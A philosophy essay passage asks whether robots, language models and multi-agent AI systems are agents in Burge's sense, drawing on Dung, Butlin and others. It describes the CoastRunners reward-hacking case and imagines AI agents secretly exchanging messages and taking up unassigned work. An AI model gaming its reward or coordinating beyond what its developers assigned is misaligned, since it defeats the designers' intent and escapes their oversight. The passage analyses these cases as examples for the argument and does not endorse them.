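Robots can have passive behavior too. Many industrial robots cut the power to their motors when a sensor detects a collision. The whole robot stops, but a safety circuit stops it without involving the planner. This fits Burge's description of freezing in fright better than real freezing does, because the circuit's function is to shut down whatever was controlling the robot. The same robot can also hold still because its task requires it, such as when someone is taking a tool from its hand. The two cases show a clear contrast between active and passive behavior in one machine, and Burge never provides such a contrast for a paramecium.

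Dung mentions a robot that selects all its movements at random. It moves without outside intervention and affects the world, so in a sense it is autonomous and efficacious, but Dung says it has no goals and so is not an agent. The robot would be a problem for the view that moving the whole body is enough for agency, because a random process could drive both its legs in perfect step, as calcium drove the cilia of Naitoh and Kaneko's dead paramecia. Burge can deny that the robot is an agent because its movements have no function, which is one reason his account needs a standard of success.

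*Machine Intentions* describes another doubt about robots, which is that a skeptic may hold that engineers have completely determined a robot's purpose, so a Mars rover's actions only extend the agency of the people who built it. This seems to be Desmond's lawnmower argument again, and it has the same weakness. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, so if a rover uses its cameras to steer around a rock, its designers learn of the rock too late to have done the steering. The skeptic may still be right that the *purpose* of the steering belongs to the designers, but that is a claim about norms, not about where the movement comes from.

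### Many agents working together

In June 2025, Anthropic described a system for answering research questions. A lead agent divides a question into parts and starts several other agents, which search at the same time and report back. The lead agent then decides whether to search further and writes the answer. In early versions, the lead agent gave vague instructions, and some of the other agents ran the same searches. Anthropic reduced the duplication by having the lead agent describe each task in more detail.

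Here one can draw the boundary around the whole group, since the lead agent coordinates the others, they exist only for this question, and the answer draws on all of them. Someone could also describe the same system as one AI agent that runs copies of itself as subsystems. Burge's account gives no way to choose between these descriptions. The only criterion it gave for white blood cells was that they belong to a larger organism, and for software, belonging to a larger system can take only a line in a configuration file.

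Groups of AI agents might also coordinate without being designed to. Suppose developers set a hundred agents to work separately, but the agents find a way to exchange messages, and half of them join a project that nobody assigned. The agents would affect one another's behavior, but it wouldn't follow that the hundred formed an individual, just as people who join a riot don't become a single organism. The fact that half stayed out would suggest that nothing controlled the whole group the way membrane voltage controls a paramecium's cilia.

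*How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (Tomasello, 2025) argues that the animals on the evolutionary line to humans had a series of increasingly complex forms of agency, and that humans then formed shared agencies by communicating in language. Individual agency came first in this sequence, and shared agency built on it. AI agents that exchange messages also coordinate through language. If they follow the same pattern, a group of them can act together only if each member is already an agent, so belonging to a group would not make a member an agent if it failed the other questions.

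McAdam's football team is a better model of how a group could be an individual. A team scores because rules and positions give its players' movements a role in something the team does. Anthropic assigned such roles in the research system. The hundred agents in the imagined case might divide up work as they went, but their developers gave them no common assignment, and it's hard to say what would count as success for all of them.

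### Whether training can give a machine norms

Designed functions, unlike natural norms, depend on people's attitudes. A thermostat can work badly, but its function is to control the temperature because people wanted it to do that. If they had built the same device as a sculpture that clicks in cold weather, a room at the wrong temperature would not be a failure.

A norm doesn't become natural by outlasting the people who made it, even if their attitudes matter only at the beginning. It seems true that a thermostat would still be broken if its switch jammed after everyone who used it had died. But a street sign pointing the wrong way would also still be wrong after the town had emptied, and its norm is thoroughly conventional.

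Training makes the comparison with organisms more interesting. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different outputs, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. Take a system that chooses between left and right and goes left with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)),

where *z* is a number that training can change. A standard rule adds the reward times (1 − *p*) to *z* each time the system goes left. If *z* starts at 0, the system goes left half the time. Suppose that left earns a reward of 1 and right earns nothing. After the system has gone left once, *z* is 0.5 and *p* rises to about 62 percent. After a second time, it is about 71 percent. Nobody told the system to go left. It has the tendency because going left had a good result, which is also roughly how a biologist would explain why paramecia back away from obstacles.

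Training changes one system rather than how common a trait is in a population, so it is more like an animal's learning than like natural selection. People also choose the reward in training, whereas natural selection favors whatever helps organisms survive and reproduce. But the selection account of function requires only that a trait exist because of its past effects, and a trained tendency meets that condition.

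Choosing the reward also gives people less control over the resulting function than they might expect. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. They rewarded it for points, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the system learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet it scored about 20 percent higher than human players on average.

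The boat failed by the designers' standard but succeeded by the one training established, because circling had earned the reward and the boat circled for that reason. Nobody valued circling, and the researchers could have been wrong about what the training had favored. By contrast, a standard based on a preference for pretty paths under the microscope depends on the observer who has that preference. Training can therefore establish a standard that differs from what anyone wanted, although that standard still depends partly on people, because someone decided that points would count.

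Shepherds bred border collies to crouch and stare at sheep by keeping the dogs that did it well. The shepherds' wishes partly explain the tendency, but the dog is still the one crouching, and it can do so well or badly. Someone who denies that machines have norms can answer that a collie also has needs that don't depend on herding. Breeding added a function to an animal that already had others, whereas training has to supply all of an AI system's functions.

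### Learning from results and learning from examples

In supervised learning, a system learns from examples of correct outputs rather than from rewards, adjusting its weights to produce similar outputs. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that reinforcement learning produces agents and supervised learning does not. Both kinds of system meet conditions that Dretske set for agency, because both learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs. But reinforcement learning also takes account of an output's instrumental value, meaning what it makes possible later. According to Butlin, supervised systems only learn to produce better outputs for individual inputs.

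In a board game, for example, one move might capture a piece worth 5 points but set up no further captures, while another captures nothing immediately but sets up the capture of a piece worth 10. A system trained to maximize its total reward learns to make the second move, and so learns to use the effect of its outputs on its later inputs.

On Butlin's view, whether a language model is an agent depends on how it was trained. In the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts the next token of text that people have already written. Its predictions don't change the text that comes next, so it can't learn what its outputs lead to. Many developers then use reinforcement learning on tasks with several steps, in which an early mistake changes what the model has to deal with later. On Butlin's view, a model might therefore become an agent partway through its training, although the versions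 before and after could give very similar replies to a simple question.

Dung adopts a related condition from Butlin, that behavior which depends on instrumental value contributes to planning only if the system has learned the connection between the two. If engineers wrote the connection in, Dung thinks they still largely control the behavior. He makes the same point about autonomy, which he says requires a system to be able to develop goals its designer didn't give it. Cats do this easily, since they acquire new preferences throughout their lives.

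A paramecium would do badly by these standards, because it inherits its avoiding reaction and could learn little. Burge doesn't make learning a condition of action, and he is right not to. A newborn foal stands up and walks within a few hours, and it would be odd to say that its first steps are less its own doing than what it learns to do later. Learning affects how far an animal can adapt, but by Burge's formula a robot with a hand-written program could coordinate its whole body as well as one with a trained program. Training does affect where the robot's standard of success comes from.

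Dung also reports Butlin's stronger claim that some reinforcement learning systems act for reasons. These systems use a model of how each output changes the world to work out which output leads to the best result. Dung replies that this is only a sophisticated form of goal-directedness. He thinks acting for reasons may require a system to reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them, which perhaps only people and some intelligent animals can do. This dispute doesn't affect primitive agency, since the paramecium has neither a model nor reasons.

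### The case for self-maintenance

Other researchers think training is the wrong place to look for norms. In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), Johannes Jaeger argues that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and won't be. Gardner and Baulin (2025) separate "agentic" systems, which include programs built on language models, from "agential" ones, which produce themselves and are so far only biological. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (2025), Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency because they stay within objectives that people programmed into them.

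The organizational account of norms gives this position its best support. A paramecium that stops finding food runs out of material for its membrane and eventually dies, so its failure is bad for the paramecium itself, without anyone having to decide that it is. A language model that gives a terrible answer has the same weights afterward, and a robot that drops groceries remains as sturdy as before. The robot's owner may scrap it, but then the harm comes from the owner's disappointment. On this view, training can shape a machine's behavior extensively without making the results matter to the machine.

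Robots that return to a charger when the battery runs low don't do much to change this. Charging lets the robot continue working, but it doesn't build or repair the robot's motors, and a robot with an empty battery stays intact. A stronger reply would need a machine that made its own parts and would fall apart if it stopped making them. Nothing in principle seems to prevent this, so the argument counts only against present machines, though Jaeger's title is more pessimistic about future ones.

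Formosa and colleagues' point about programmed objectives is less persuasive by itself. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) points to the legal sense of "agent", in which one person acts on behalf of another. A lawyer who sells a house for a client pursues an objective that the client gave her, and she is certainly acting. The lawyer does differ in having aims of her own, such as earning a fee, and in being able to refuse the work, but the question is again whether the system has any norms besides the ones people gave it. The boat in CoastRunners also shows that a system can pursue its programmed objective and still do something its programmers never had in mind.

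Burge bases biological norms on selection, so he can't simply adopt the argument from self-maintenance. A critic of AI who relies on that argument is using a different account, which has its own difficulties with the *Antechinus* that dies from mating. Burge's account is closer to that of the defenders of training. To exclude trained machines, he would have to add that the selection must be natural, or that the functions must contribute to survival and reproduction. He says both about organisms. Whether he needs to say them about every agent depends on why he says them, and he introduced biological functions to explain living things, not to exclude anything else.

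Training can set a norm for the whole system. When developers reward a robot for putting the groceries away, the reward depends on the final result, not on how well each part did, so a weak grip can contribute to success if the arm compensates for it. Rewarding the result differs from rewarding each part much as feeding a paramecium differs from opening its calcium channels. But the norm covers only what took part in the training. If engineers later connect the model to a new memory or to other agents, training has set no norm for the combination, and the only one left is what the user wants.

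### Whether an agent must be alive

Dung thinks an account of agency should allow for agents with different origins and made of different materials. He argues that an AI system that behaved and functioned exactly like a human would surely be an agent, so the account shouldn't rule it out in advance. Researchers might still discover that only living things can have what agency requires. He also assumes that artificial agency is possible, because an account that excluded it couldn't be used to describe how AI systems differ. That is a good reason to want some term for comparing AI systems, but it isn't evidence that they belong to the kind Burge was describing.

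Someone who reads "organism" literally can give this sort of reply. Burge begins from kinds of activity that zoologists study. Pollon also requires an account of basic agency to identify a biological type that fits into a standard scheme of biological classification. A robot that plugs itself into a charger takes in energy but doesn't eat, and no robot mates. If eating and mating are central examples of primitive action, then machines don't perform most kinds of primitive action.

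But Pollon's own comparison with camouflage suggests that a biological category can extend beyond biology. A painted tank is camouflaged in the same sense as a moth, although tanks didn't evolve. Similarly, a robot that finds its way around a warehouse is navigating, as an ant does when it finds its way home. Eating is less like camouflage, since it involves a body that turns food into more of itself. Some of Burge's examples therefore apply to machines and others don't, and nothing in his formula makes eating more important than navigating.

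The answers in the table hold if "organism" can mean any individual. If it can't, every answer in the last column is no.

| System | Is there a clear individual? | Does something coordinate its parts? | Where would its standard of success come from? | Could it act in Burge's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, if it is only the device on the wall | No | Its designers | No |
| Language model, one reply | No | To some extent, within the reply | Training | Doubtful |
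| AI agent with tools and memory | Partly by convention | Yes, while its record links the steps | Training and the user's request | Possibly |
| Robot with planner and controller | Yes, its body | Yes | Training or design | Yes, if such norms are enough |
| Many agents together | Sometimes, if they have assigned roles | Sometimes | Usually only the designers or users | Rarely as a group |

The thermostat is excluded whatever "organism" means, since a living thing with only one reflex pathway would fail for the same reason. The word's meaning also matters little for the single reply, where the main problem is finding something that persists long enough to behave. It matters more for the robot, which has a body, parts that work under common control, and both passive and active behavior. If the robot doesn't act, the reason must be that it isn't alive or that nothing is at stake for it, and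 Burge's formula states only the first.
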